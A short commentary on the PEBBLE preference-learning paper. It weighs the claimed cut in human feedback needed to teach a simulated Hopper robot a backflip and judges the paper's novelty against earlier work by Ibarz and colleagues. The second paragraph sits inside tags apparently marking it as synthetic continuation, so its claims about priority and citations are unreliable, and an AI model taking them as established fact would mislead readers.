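Teaching the Hopper to backflip took one-eighteenth as many human answers as in 2017. A reduction that large would make it practical for one person to teach a robot several tricks in an afternoon. But the people who answered knew the method well, and nobody scored either backflip, so the true reduction is uncertain. Robot-arm tasks still needed far more answers.

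*PEBBLE* can't claim to have introduced a new way of reusing old experience, but it has a fairly strong claim to being the first paper to show how much this reuse and the practice period reduce the number of answers needed. Ibarz and colleagues had used off-policy learning but hadn't tested whether it reduced that number. ICML tells its reviewers to consider whether missing references would change a paper's conclusions. A proper discussion of the 2016 method would have changed how *PEBBLE* describes relabelling, but not its results.
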